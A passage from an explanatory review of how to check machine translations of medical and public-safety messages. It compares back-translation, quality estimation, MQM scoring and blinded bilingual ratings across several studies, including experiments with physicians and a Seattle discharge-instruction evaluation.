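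By the first count, 8% of the Spanish texts were bad. Of the 96 whose back-translation looked fine, 6 (6.3%) were bad, so a clean back-translation gave the clinician almost no new information. A suspicious back-translation was much more informative, since two of the four came from bad Spanish. Approving every instruction unread would have been right 92 times out of 100. Approving only those with a clean back-translation would have been right just as often, because the check caught two bad texts but also raised two false alarms. The check still did some good, because a false alarm does far less harm than a dangerous leaflet.

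The six instructions with hidden errors had complex sentences and involved medication, the kind of text where such errors matter most. In one, the Spanish left a drug dose ambiguous but the English back-translation did not, and three of the four bilingual raters considered the Spanish unsafe. Across the whole set, instructions that mentioned a medicine had about five times the odds of an unsafe translation, with a very wide margin of error (1.07 to 22.7).

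An important weakness of these counts is that the bilingual raters who judged the back-translations had also seen the Spanish, unlike a nurse who reads only English. Based on the average ratings, a separate panel of four English-only health workers called a back-translation unsafe about 30 times in 400 judgements, compared with about 5 times for the four bilingual raters. The researchers did not report how many of the extra warnings were for bad translations. English-only staff may have caught more than a quarter of the bad translations, or they may just have raised more false alarms.

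### Comparing back-translation with a direct reading

*Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) examined how professionals use the method, drawing on records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey, which had checked its questionnaires with back-translation. Behr had additional people repeat the comparison between the originals and the back-translations, and they did not consistently flag the same problems as the official check. Everyone compared the same two texts, so the translators didn't cause the inconsistency. The Arizona raters were inconsistent too, with the two full panels agreeing on the safety of only 73 of the 100 back-translations.

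Behr then had native speakers check the translations directly. Judged by their findings, back-translation had uncovered some real problems, but it had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems. The native speakers could have made mistakes, and slight differences in meaning that wouldn't matter in a boil-water notice can cause problems in a questionnaire. Still, the survey used independent human back-translators, so old software alone doesn't explain the errors that back-translation missed in Arizona.

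In a 2015 experiment, Epstein and colleagues tested the two kinds of check as steps in translating the Health Education Impact Questionnaire. They concluded that an expert committee added value but back-translation did not. Committee members read the translation itself and can debate whether a patient would understand a phrase. Large surveys such as the European Social Survey already work this way, with two translators, a team that reviews their work and settles their differences, and a trial of the questionnaire before it is used.

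Translators disagree about back-translation. Bundgaard and Brøgger studied 18 discussions of medical back-translation on two online forums, with posts from 2003 to 2016. One translator compared the method to judging a translation with a spelling checker. Others thought having a couple of native speakers review the translation would be at least as good, and one argued it would be cheaper. But some had worked on projects where back-translation revealed errors that ordinary review had missed, including errors in the source text. Forum posts can't show how often this happens, but it is a real advantage. For example, difficulty translating a muddled English sentence into Danish and back may reveal that the problem is in the English.

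Forum contributors also reported that some clients asked for the back-translation to be changed until it used the same words as the original, which would hide any error. One contributor had noticed colleagues translating more literally when they knew a back-translation would follow. A literal translation produces a back-translation closer to the original, but may read badly to patients.

### Why a language model may return the original

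A language model can produce a perfect back-translation without relying on the translation. In April 2025, Weigang and Brom had several systems translate the lyrics of a Chinese pop song into English and back (*The Paradox of Poetic Intent in Back-Translation*). They scored the overlap with the original Chinese using BLEU, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, scored 0.76, while Google Translate scored 0.37 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.21. When they had DeepSeek translate its English version back in a separate, manual step, its score fell to 0.28.

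Weigang and Brom attribute the high score to memorisation or some form of internal matching. If the model had memorised the song during training, it should have been able to reproduce it in the second run too. It seems more likely that the original lyrics were still available to the model in the first run, though a single song is weak evidence. The same risk arises if an office employee has ChatGPT translate a warning and then types "now put that back into English" in the same chat. The original is still in the model's input, so the model can copy it.

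Back-translating in a new chat keeps the original message out of the model's input. Using a different model for the back-translation also reduces the chance that two errors cancel out. A model that wrongly treats a Spanish word as the equivalent of an English one may make the same mistake in both directions and return the right English word. A second model is less likely to make that particular mistake, but it can still reproduce the intended meaning of a familiar kind of warning from a faulty translation.

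### Round trips as a way to rank systems

Two research groups defended round-trip translation in 2026, mainly for comparing systems. They argued that human reference translations are expensive and that language models are unreliable at judging text in languages they handle badly. After a round trip, the model only has to compare two English texts.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compares round-trip scores on a benchmark called LiT with ratings from LMArena, a site where people choose between chatbots' answers. The rank correlation was 0.94, but it covers only six entries (three models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning). With so few entries, 0.94 means that the two rankings were identical except for one pair of neighbours. The seven languages compared were all widely used ones, such as Spanish and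 Chinese, and LMArena's users rate chatbot answers in general rather than translations of warnings.

The main LiT test translates 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. One African chain runs from Swahili to Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. In the April 2026 results, 97.0% of the texts that Gemini 3 Flash translated through chains of well-resourced languages were acceptable on return. Its figure for the African and South American chains was 59.2%, where no other model exceeded 32.0%. These results help in choosing a system, but they reveal little about the translation of a single leaflet, and the score doesn't identify which of the four languages caused the damage.

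Skorobogat and colleagues also addressed the objection that systems repair bad translations when translating back. They built an extra set of 60 sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and other known traps, and the models ranked in much the same order as before. They inspected the output and found that stronger models told to translate faithfully often kept awkward wording instead of fixing it. This is encouraging because it suggests that a clear instruction can make a model behave more like a good human back-translator. The researchers still concede that a correct round trip doesn't prove that the intermediate translation was correct. Inappropriate formality, for example, can disappear when the text is translated back.

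*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the translation company RWS, is closer to what a public body would do. It translates 100 English texts, mostly single sentences, into each of 29 languages and back, using the same model for both directions but in separate requests. Three language models then score how much of the meaning survived. To validate these scores, three professional linguists rated 300 of the round trips, and their average rating correlated at 0.78 with the three models' average. But the linguists were also comparing English with English, so their ratings show that the models are fairly good at noticing when two English sentences differ in meaning, without showing that a Tigrinya reader would have understood the translation.

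In the benchmark, models often failed to preserve who did what when a passage had two people of the same gender, so "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". This matters for instructions because the same loss in a discharge leaflet could leave it unclear whether the patient or the clinic should call. Back-translation can reveal such changes, but Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the meaning was lost in the forward or the back translation, or rule out two errors that cancel each other out.

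In 2005, Somers found almost no correlation between BLEU scores for translations and for their round trips. Later researchers have found better agreement, especially for whole systems, but the Arizona data show how this agreement can still hide errors. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the bilingual raters gave the Spanish texts an average of 0.855 and the back-translations 0.857. For individual instructions, however, the quality of one accounted for only about 36% of the variation in the quality of the other. Round trips, like automatic metrics, can therefore help an agency choose between two systems, but they are not a safe way to judge a single evacuation order.

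### Machinery manuals: a direct test of hidden errors

In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (October 2026) compared back-translation with a direct check of the same texts. The texts were farm machinery manuals, which contain many of the details that make safety messages fragile: numbers, units, prohibitions and words such as "must". Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in existing translations in 24 languages. Some changed "must" to "should", some removed a "not", and others multiplied a number by ten or swapped "on" and "off".

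The study used EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, a small open language model, as both a back-translator and a checker. The back-translator translated each altered text into English, and a program looked for the planted error in the result. The checker compared the translation with the English manual and reported any differences. Oksanen tested the model in both roles before and after extra training on other manuals from the same manufacturer. The checker's training included examples with planted errors.

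| Planted errors detected | Back-translation, before training | Back-translation, after training | Direct check, before training | Direct check, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 97% | 93% | 26% | 85% |
| Units | 100% | 88% | 15% | 62% |
| Opposites ("on" for "off") | 70% | 60% | 17% | 93% |
| "Must" weakened | 94% | 30% | 20% | 96% |
| "Not" removed | 85% | 66% | 28% | 98% |
| All of these | 87% | 67% | 22% | 90% |

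The extra training made the back-translator worse at revealing changes in meaning, even though its scores on ordinary quality metrics rose. It had learned the usual wording of these manuals. When one Estonian text was altered to say that used oil "should" be collected, the trained model translated it back as "must". Oksanen found the same pattern when reading a sample without knowing which model had produced each text. The weakened obligation was visible in all 9 back-translations from the model without the extra training and in none of the 9 from the trained one. This was partly due to the training data. In 40% of the pairs where the English had a word such as "must", a faithful back-translation would not have contained one, so the model learned to add such words regardless.

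These results are a good reason for a hospital not to use a model trained on its own approved leaflets for back-translation. A general model trained on many similar warnings could plausibly have the same problem, but the untrained model's back-translations in this study hid only 3% of the weakened obligations.

The figures from before training are just as relevant, because few agencies will train their own checker. At that stage, back-translation scored 87% and the direct check 22%. A direct check depends on the skill of the person or model doing it, and this small model couldn't do the task without training. The 87% also overstates how well back-translation would work in practice. It counts errors that were still present in the English, and the program knew what to look for, whereas a tired employee comparing two pages might miss the word "should".

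The trained checker detected only 4% to 55% of numbers that had become ten times smaller, depending on the training run, and never detected when the torque unit "Nm" was cut to "N". A simple program that compared the numbers and units in the two texts detected all the planted errors of these kinds, but it also flagged 38% of harmless changes, such as a different thousands separator. On real Finnish translations, the trained checker flagged 20 of 500 passages, and only one of these contained a real difference. Evidently, it is easier to distinguish planted errors from good text than to distinguish real errors from the ordinary choices of human translators.

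A larger model may not need such training. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, compared several ways of finding errors in English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The best method was to have models stronger than the translating models judge the translations directly. Checking the 10% of passages with the worst scores would have found 81.6% of the major errors, as labelled by language models that had a human translation for reference. Adding back-translation helped only a little. The test put back-translation at a disadvantage, because it required translating back into Pali, which few models are likely to write well. Judges no stronger than the translating models also did clearly worse than the stronger judges, which is consistent with the poor results of Oksanen's untrained checker.

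### Where back-translation earns its place

Back-translation has a major advantage over a bilingual reviewer because an agency can use it at any hour, even when nobody on duty reads the language. It can immediately show an English speaker that a paragraph is missing, an instruction is reversed or a number is wrong. In an experiment with physicians that Oksanen cites, back-translation revealed a critical error in a medication instruction more often than quality estimation did. An employee can also act on the results, for example by rewriting a sentence that is repeatedly garbled in the back-translation.

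Back-translation works best when the model translating the text back has as little help as possible. The checker should use a new chat, preferably with a different model, and tell the model to translate the text exactly, without correcting it. Checking each "not", "must", "unless" and number is safer than reading for general sense, because a single changed word is easy to miss in an otherwise faithful paragraph. It is also worth having a strong language model separately compare the source text with the translation, since this can catch errors that don't show up in the back-translation.

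If the back-translation looks wrong, the agency should hold the message or simplify the source text until someone can check the translation. A back-translation that looks right is weaker evidence about the translation's quality, particularly in a low-resource language. Ticona and Anastasopoulos found that systems translate into English better than out of it. The system that back-translates a poor Tigrinya sentence may therefore be more capable than the one that wrote it, and this combination is the most likely to produce good English from a warning that Tigrinya readers can't follow.

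## Experiments with people who cannot read the translation they must approve

Someone who has to approve a translated leaflet they cannot read may share a bad translation or hold back a good one. Several research groups have put people in this position, given them some form of feedback on the translation, and recorded their decisions.

### Sixty-five physicians and 28 discharge sentences

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to hospital practice, reported in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Almost half saw patients with limited English every day, and about three in ten used Google Translate for discharge instructions at least once a month.

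The researchers took 28 sentences from six real emergency department discharge instructions, written in San Francisco between 2016 and 2021, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. The paper gives no date for the translations. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of them adequate and 13 inadequate. Nine of the 28 carried a moderate, high or life-threatening clinical risk. The researchers chose these sentences because they were likely to be mistranslated, so errors were far more common than in an ordinary leaflet.

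Each physician first saw every English sentence with only its Chinese translation. They decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then went through the same 28 sentences again with feedback. Thirty-five physicians, chosen at random, saw Google Translate's back-translation, and the other 30 saw a label based on COMET-QE, a quality-estimation program. The three possible labels were that the meaning was consistent with the source, that the translation retained most of the meaning, and that it preserved only some of it. COMET-QE scores can range from −1 to 1, but the middle label covered only those from 0.072 to 0.101, so a drop of 0.03 could change the label from the best to the worst.

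Mehandru and colleagues measured performance by confidence-weighted accuracy, which punishes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. For $S$ sentences it is

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} d_s \, \frac{c_s}{5}$$

where $c_s$ is the physician's confidence, and $d_s$ is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. The right decision is to share an adequate translation and withhold an inadequate one. A physician who is right about three sentences with confidence 4 and wrong about one with confidence 2 gets (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.5. The published scores appear to be this number times 100. If so, a physician with a steady confidence of 3 would score 20 by being right two times out of three.

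The quality-estimation group improved from 11.2 to 19.6, while the back-translation group improved only from 7.9 to 8.6. The final gap of 11 points was statistically significant, but 3.3 points of it existed before anyone saw feedback.

On dangerous sentences the result went the other way. The paper lists seven examples, with the percentage of each group that made the right decision:

| Content of the sentence | Clinical risk of its translation | Back-translation | Quality estimation |
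|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and change of medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

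In the antibiotic case, 33 of 35 physicians with a back-translation withheld the text, compared with 16 of 30 with a quality label. COMET-QE had rated two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent in meaning and five as retaining most of the meaning, and had given only two the worst label. The physicians' first decisions on the seven sentences with better labels aren't in the paper, so reassuring labels may have contributed as much to the gap as alarming back-translations.

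### Better judgement or more caution?

Mehandru and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feedback are complementary because quality estimation helps people rely on good translations and back-translation helps them detect critical errors. But a physician who withheld all 28 sentences without reading them would also have stopped every dangerous one, so the 94% is impressive only if the same people were willing to share the good translations.

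The back-translation group seems to have been more cautious about approving translations. It did better than the quality-estimation group on inadequate sentences but worse on adequate ones, a pattern that greater caution alone would produce. The overall score also supports this explanation. The back-translation group gained only 0.7 points across 15 adequate and 13 inadequate sentences, so a loss on the adequate sentences must have nearly cancelled any gain on the inadequate ones. For example, a gain of 20 points on the inadequate sentences would imply a loss of 16 on the adequate ones.

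A rough calculation suggests how many good translations a physician might withhold along with the bad ones. At a steady confidence of 3, a score of 8.6 means judging 16 of 28 sentences correctly. A physician with that score who withheld 80% of the bad translations would also have withheld about 63% of the good ones. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 8% of Chinese sentences in such instructions had potentially harmful errors. At that rate, the physician would withhold about six harmful sentences and 58 others out of every 100.

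Caution probably isn't the whole explanation. Confidence-weighted accuracy would also stay flat if back-translation made people more accurate but less sure of themselves. The physicians clearly reacted to what they read, since their success ranged from 97% on the epilepsy sentence to 31% on the one about ibuprofen. The Chinese version of the epilepsy sentence gave the diagnosis as something like "seizure of seizure", which would worry any reader if the back-translation kept that wording. Other back-translations were merely clumsy. A sentence about fainting "after getting an IV placed" came back as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection", and an English speaker can't tell whether the Chinese is equally odd. The back-translations probably alerted the physicians to some real errors but also made them suspect many acceptable translations.

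Withholding a translation would also have done unusually little harm in this experiment, because the researchers told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instruction with the patient. People who get a boil-water notice have usually had no such conversation, so a public body that holds back a good translation does more harm.

Back-translation can also make people too confident. Mehandru and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, in which people wrote messages in a language they did not speak, for tasks such as booking a hotel room. Seeing a back-translation made them much more confident but did not improve the translations. The physicians, who saw many faulty sentences, rated their confidence in using back-translation at work at only 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for quality estimation. People probably react to how natural the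 back-translated English looks.

### Four kinds of feedback compared

A later experiment makes it possible to separate judgement from caution. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, first unaided and then with one of four kinds of feedback:

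- error highlights, which marked suspect words in the Spanish text
- a short explanation of the translation's quality, written by Llama 3 70B
- a back-translation by Google Translate
- a table of AskQE's questions, with the answers from the original beside those from the back-translation.

Ten of the translations were safe to share and ten needed a bilingual review. Most of the unsafe ones had a planted critical error, such as a changed meaning or an omission.

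The table shows how often people were right and how many translations they chose to share. The sharing rates are calculated from the paper's counts of how people changed their minds.

| Feedback | Right decisions, before → after | Safe translations shared, before → after | Unsafe translations shared, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 65.9% → 76.5% | 78% → 85% | 46% → 31% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% → 71.6% | 69% → 81% | 49% → 38% |
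| Explanation | 63.4% → 69.3% | 73% → 69% | 47% → 32% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% → 64.7% | 73% → 75% | 53% → 46% |

Here, back-translation clearly improved people's judgement. The group that saw it chose to share 214 of 360 translations both before and after the feedback, but more of these were safe afterwards. The explanations had a more mixed effect. They kept people from sharing many unsafe translations, but people also shared slightly fewer safe ones. People who saw explanations abandoned a correct decision in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for back-translation.

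Back-translation raised accuracy the most, as Oksanen's summary of this experiment says, by 11.3 percentage points against 10.6 for the question table. The question-table group still finished with the highest accuracy, but its 4.9-point lead over back-translation was not statistically significant, and it had already been 5.6 points ahead before either group received any help. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer one to the other. Both did better than error highlights, the only feedback that didn't significantly improve people's decisions.

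The highlights failed because they marked which Spanish words were suspect without showing what those words meant, which one participant called "so pointless". Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well the other three aids worked. They rated the explanations, back-translation and the question table equally helpful (4.39 out of 5), although the explanations improved accuracy only about half as much as the other two.

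Back-translation improved judgement here, whereas it seems mainly to have made the physicians cautious. One likely reason is the quality of the safe translations. They were professional translations, some with a small planted flaw, so they probably came back as natural English and the planted errors stood out. The physicians, by contrast, were comparing one imperfect machine translation with another. The Spanish examples were also unusually clear-cut. Five bilingual annotators agreed only moderately on 40 candidates, and the researchers kept the 20 with the most agreement. Real notices are more likely to be borderline cases, so the accuracy figures are probably too high for them.

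Even under these conditions, people given the most effective feedback would have shared almost a third of the unsafe translations. An agency could reduce that figure by having two employees check each text and publishing only if both approve, but two people reading the same misleading back-translation may well make the same mistake.

### When highlights lead to too many alarms

Highlights may work better when people can read the marked words. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 45 participants listened to French recordings and read English translations made by Whisper, a speech-recognition and translation program. For each sentence, participants could accept the machine's version or give up points for a professional one. A language model then used the finished passage to answer a question,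 and participants lost points if a remaining error made the answer wrong.

With highlights, the model answered 70.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.6% without help. But participants' average score fell from 46.9 to 38.5 points, because they tended to send every highlighted sentence to the professional. A hospital that judged such a tool only by the errors it stopped would miss this drop in score. With just 15 people in each condition, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

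Practice helped people who knew some French, but those with only basic knowledge barely improved over the 16 questions and tended to pay for more sentences as they went on. This suggests that staff who don't know a language won't become good judges of its translations through experience alone, even when they learn the outcome of each decision.

### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

Without useful feedback, people have little to judge a translation by except how it reads. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read four short Spanish messages with English translations. For each one, they rated the translation, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and rated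 their confidence.

The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two had errors. Some visitors got clumsy translations that still pointed to the right picture, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a message about a stringed instrument. Others got fluent translations with the wrong meaning. In one, the Spanish speaker had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English translation began "Write letters and signs". The right picture showed lettering on a floor, and the wrong one showed handwritten notes on a wall.

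The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error, and the misleading translations didn't make their choices less accurate. The 353 with some Spanish noticed the clumsy translations but not the fluent, wrong ones, which led them to choose the wrong picture more often. The 63 with no Spanish were misled too, and they didn't reliably notice even the clumsy translations. This is surprising because native English speakers had spotted the same problems when the researchers tested the material. This group was small, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect.

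Visitors were about as confident with a misleading translation as with a correct one, so an agency can't rely on its employees' doubts to identify which translations need a second look. Visitors with some Spanish caught awkward wording but missed the important errors, so the agency should also be wary of using a colleague who knows a bit of Spanish as a reviewer.

Xiao and colleagues argue that people without Spanish relied on bad translations because they had no way of evaluating them, not because they trusted them. This fits the results, but the task also left them little choice. They had to pick a picture and couldn't ask anyone for help, so it made sense to follow the English translation. A health department can hold a text back or pay a translator. But the museum visitors could at least read the translation, whereas a sender who knows no Chinese can't even tell whether a Chinese leaflet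 is clumsily written.

Back-translation gives the sender two English texts to compare, but people can still overlook missing content. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people an English text beside a second one, which was presented as the result of translating the first into Chinese and back but had actually been prepared in advance. One version of the second text was easy to read but left out or simplified a good deal, while the other kept more of the original.

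For simple children's stories with sentences of about 15 words, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words, the difference was 0.02 points, even though the easier version had lost far more. Participants rated overall quality, so some may have noticed the losses and still preferred the readable text. There were only two texts of each kind, and the two kinds differed in more than sentence length. Still, a long discharge instruction full of drug names could plausibly be just as hard to compare. Splitting it into short sentences before translating would make the comparison easier.

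### No target-language reader took part

In both experiments on sharing, a "right" decision is one that agrees with bilingual people who had decided in advance which translations were acceptable. Mehandru and colleagues asked both their bilingual physicians and the participants to judge whether a patient who reads only Chinese would understand each sentence, but no such patient read the translations. Patients might have struggled with sentences that the physicians approved, or understood some that they rejected, as most Chinese speakers understood the badly chosen verb for "cover" in the earthquake advice. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that a matching study with Spanish speakers is still needed. Without one, a high score shows that staff can predict a bilingual reviewer's verdict, but it doesn't show that their readers will be safe.

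The systems are also old. The Google Translate output in the physicians' study dates from 2023 at the latest, and the quality-estimation program from 2021. A current language model would probably make fewer errors in Chinese discharge instructions and give more useful explanations than Llama 3 did, so the scores for quality estimation and explanations are a poor basis for choosing a tool in late 2026.

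Newer systems haven't removed the problem. In *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a collection of deliberately difficult texts, current language models still made errors, and other models acting as judges often gave the faulty translations high scores. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports that three commercial models conveyed the main ideas of ancient Greek medical prose, but their fluent English could hide serious errors in technical terms. Both papers used unusually hard material, so they don't show how often a modern system would mistranslate a hospital leaflet.

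Better translation may make the sender's task harder in one way. When nearly half the sentences are faulty, as in the physicians' experiment, a suspicious reader is often right. If only one in 200 is faulty, a reader who wrongly rejects 5% of good sentences will raise about ten false alarms for every real error. Staff who keep finding that their alarms were false are likely to stop looking closely, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

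## Blinded ratings by bilingual experts

Most hospital studies ask professional translators, interpreters or bilingual clinicians to judge the translation directly, instead of relying on a sender who can't read it. In the stricter studies, the raters are blinded, meaning they don't know whether a machine or a person wrote the translation.

### Scales, error marks and comparisons

Hospital researchers mostly use five-point scales on which 5 is the best score. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) had native speakers of seven languages rate 20 common phrases on four such scales: fluency, adequacy, meaning (whether the substance and connotations of the original survive) and severity (how any errors would probably affect the patient's care). Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) use the same four scales in *Accuracy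 of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*.

The severity scale measures an error's likely harm. A score of 1 means that the error harms the patient, 2 that it impairs care, 3 that it delays care, 4 that its effect is unclear and 5 that it has no effect. Martos and colleagues call errors scored 1 to 3 "clinically impactful".

Translation companies more often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. The rater highlights each error, assigns it to a category and decides how serious it is. The current version, which Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, has seven main categories, such as accuracy, terminology and style. A missing word is an omission, which is a type of accuracy error. By default, each error costs a number of penalty points:

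- 0 for a neutral one, such as a change that the rater would merely prefer
- 1 for a minor one, with a limited effect on how usable or understandable the text is
- 5 for a major one, such as a significant change of meaning
- 25 for a critical one, which makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

In comparative judgement, the rater sees two translations of the same passage and says which is better. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that this costs about a third less than MQM. They also had professional translators do MQM with two translations side by side. For Chinese to English, the translators marked more major accuracy errors than when they saw one translation at a time, and they had previously overlooked many of the extra errors. For English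 to German, the proportions hardly changed. A phrase that appears in only one of the two translations may stand out, which could help a rater spot a missing "not".

The simplest way to rate a translation is with a yes-or-no question. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* reproduces guidelines that professional translators used to sort critical errors into categories, such as added or lost hate speech. The researchers then used only whether a sentence contained any critical error.

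### One missing "not" under each instrument

Suppose the translated boil-water notice loses its "not" and tells residents: "Drink the tap water until further notice. Boil water for one minute before use." A competent rater might record the error like this:

| Instrument | Result for the faulty notice |
|---|---|
| Five-point scales | Fluency 5, adequacy 4, meaning 1, severity 1 |
| MQM with default weights | Accuracy, omission, critical: 25 points |
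| MQM with the weights used at WMT | Accuracy, omission, major: 5 points |
| Comparative judgement | Depends on the other translation |
| Yes-or-no question | Contains a critical error |

Averaging the four scales hides the danger that the severity score shows clearly. The faulty notice averages 2.75. A clumsy but safe version ("Water of tap no drink until new notice") might get 1 for fluency and 4 on the other three scales, for an average of 3.25, only half a point higher.

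The WMT weights are poorly suited to safety messages. They have no critical level, so a missing "not" gets the same penalty as five slightly awkward phrases. Gibberish gets a penalty of 25 points, five times as much as a missing "not", although it is less dangerous than a reversed instruction.

With the default weights, the result depends on the length of the text. The basic MQM score is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{penalty points}}{\text{number of words}}\right)$$

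The English notice has 16 words, so a single critical error gives a score of −56, which no agency would accept. The same error gives 97.5 in a 1,000-word leaflet and 99.5 in a 5,000-word flood guide. Lommel and colleagues mention possible pass marks of 99.5 for legal translations and 97.2 for online help that users write for each other. The leaflet would pass at 97.2 and the flood guide at either mark. Many organisations therefore fail any text with a critical error, whatever its score, and a public body should do the same for safety messages. Giving critical errors more weight also helps. The European Parliament's translation service multiplies minor errors by 50, major ones by 150 and critical ones by 1,500, so a critical error counts as much as ten major ones instead of five (*Calculation of Quality Mark*, 2024).

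Comparative judgement can't show whether either translation is safe. If two systems both drop the "not" from a warning, the rater will call it a tie or prefer the translation that reads better. The method is useful for choosing a system, but someone still has to check the chosen system's translations before publication.

### The Seattle study: design

Martos and colleagues compared machine translation with professional translation at Seattle Children's Hospital. They selected 34 discharge instructions that the hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024, covering a range of diagnoses. The instructions ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243. Real instructions are often harder to read and less complete than the model leaflets that earlier studies used. However, 27 of the 34 consisted of template text, so the study provides less evidence about what doctors type themselves.

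The machine translations came from Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's dedicated translation system. The paper appeared in September 2025 but does not give the date of the translations. The hospital had also considered a large language model, but its language staff preferred the dedicated system after trying both on two instructions per language, and its informatics leaders feared that a language model would invent text. We can therefore learn little about language models from the results.

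The team tried to improve the system by adapting it with the hospital's translated leaflets, 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Bilingual staff blindly compared the output of the adapted and standard systems and found an improvement only in Vietnamese, so the team used the adapted system for that language and the standard one for the others. Microsoft did not offer a way to adapt the system for Somali.

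A commercial translation agency produced the human versions. The researchers cut each instruction into sections of about 30 to 80 words, 148 in all. Two professional translators per language, who had not worked on the translations, practised together on six instructions and then each rated about half the sections. They saw the whole English instruction for context but were not told who or what had translated each section. The same person rated both versions of a section, so that a strict rater would be equally strict with both, but never rated one straight after the other. When a rater was unsure whether an error mattered clinically, two paediatricians decided.

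The blinding was probably imperfect. Martos and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have recognised machine output by its style, and the Somali output was so poor that raters almost certainly recognised it. Raters who suspect a machine may look harder for mistakes, which could have widened the gap a little but is unlikely to explain a difference of two points out of five.

### Results in four languages

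Each cell gives the average score for the machine translations, followed by the average for the professional ones.

| Language | Fluency | Adequacy | Meaning | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.82 / 4.20 | 4.61 / 4.70 | 4.46 / 4.54 | 4.66 / 4.69 |
| Chinese | 3.02 / 3.91 | 4.23 / 4.72 | 3.31 / 4.26 | 3.45 / 4.35 |
| Vietnamese | 3.01 / 3.70 | 3.82 / 4.36 | 3.45 / 4.03 | 3.59 / 4.42 |
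| Somali | 2.08 / 3.79 | 2.59 / 4.45 | 2.31 / 4.28 | 2.43 / 4.47 |

In Spanish the machine nearly matched the professionals on everything except fluency. In the other three languages it did clearly worse on all four scales. The counts of clinically impactful errors show what these averages mean for patients:

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
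|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The Chinese translations scored 4.23 out of 5 for adequacy, but more than half of the sections contained an error that could at least delay care. A hospital that asked its raters only about adequacy would have had little reason to suspect these errors.

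Some errors were absurd. In one translation, patients could expect "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation, which the raters scored 2. Others were easier to miss. One translation used "test tube" for the nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, in an instruction to parents to check its position before each feed. Another omitted the instruction to take rescue medicines when a child's symptoms worsened. The raters scored both 1.

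The professionals' errors matter almost as much as the machine's. In Chinese, 59% of their instructions had at least one clinically impactful error. Instructions averaged between four and five sections, so errors in one section out of five can leave most instructions with at least one error. Strict raters may also explain part of the 59%, because different people rated each language and Martos and colleagues warn against comparing languages. Still, most of the professional Chinese translations would have failed a rule that every translation must be free of such errors. Without the professional translations for comparison, readers might have blamed the machine for every faulty instruction.

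In Spanish, the professional and machine translations each had ten faulty sections, but the professionals' were in four of the 34 instructions and the machine's were in eight. Each family receives a whole instruction, so machine translation would have given twice as many families a faulty one. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance (P = .22).

### What "non-inferior" means

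An ordinary statistical test checks whether two averages differ. If it finds no difference, the translations may be equally good, or the study may have been too small to detect the gap. In a non-inferiority test, researchers first decide how much worse the machine translations can be before the difference matters. They then assume that the machine translations are at least that much worse, and drop the assumption only if the data rule it out.

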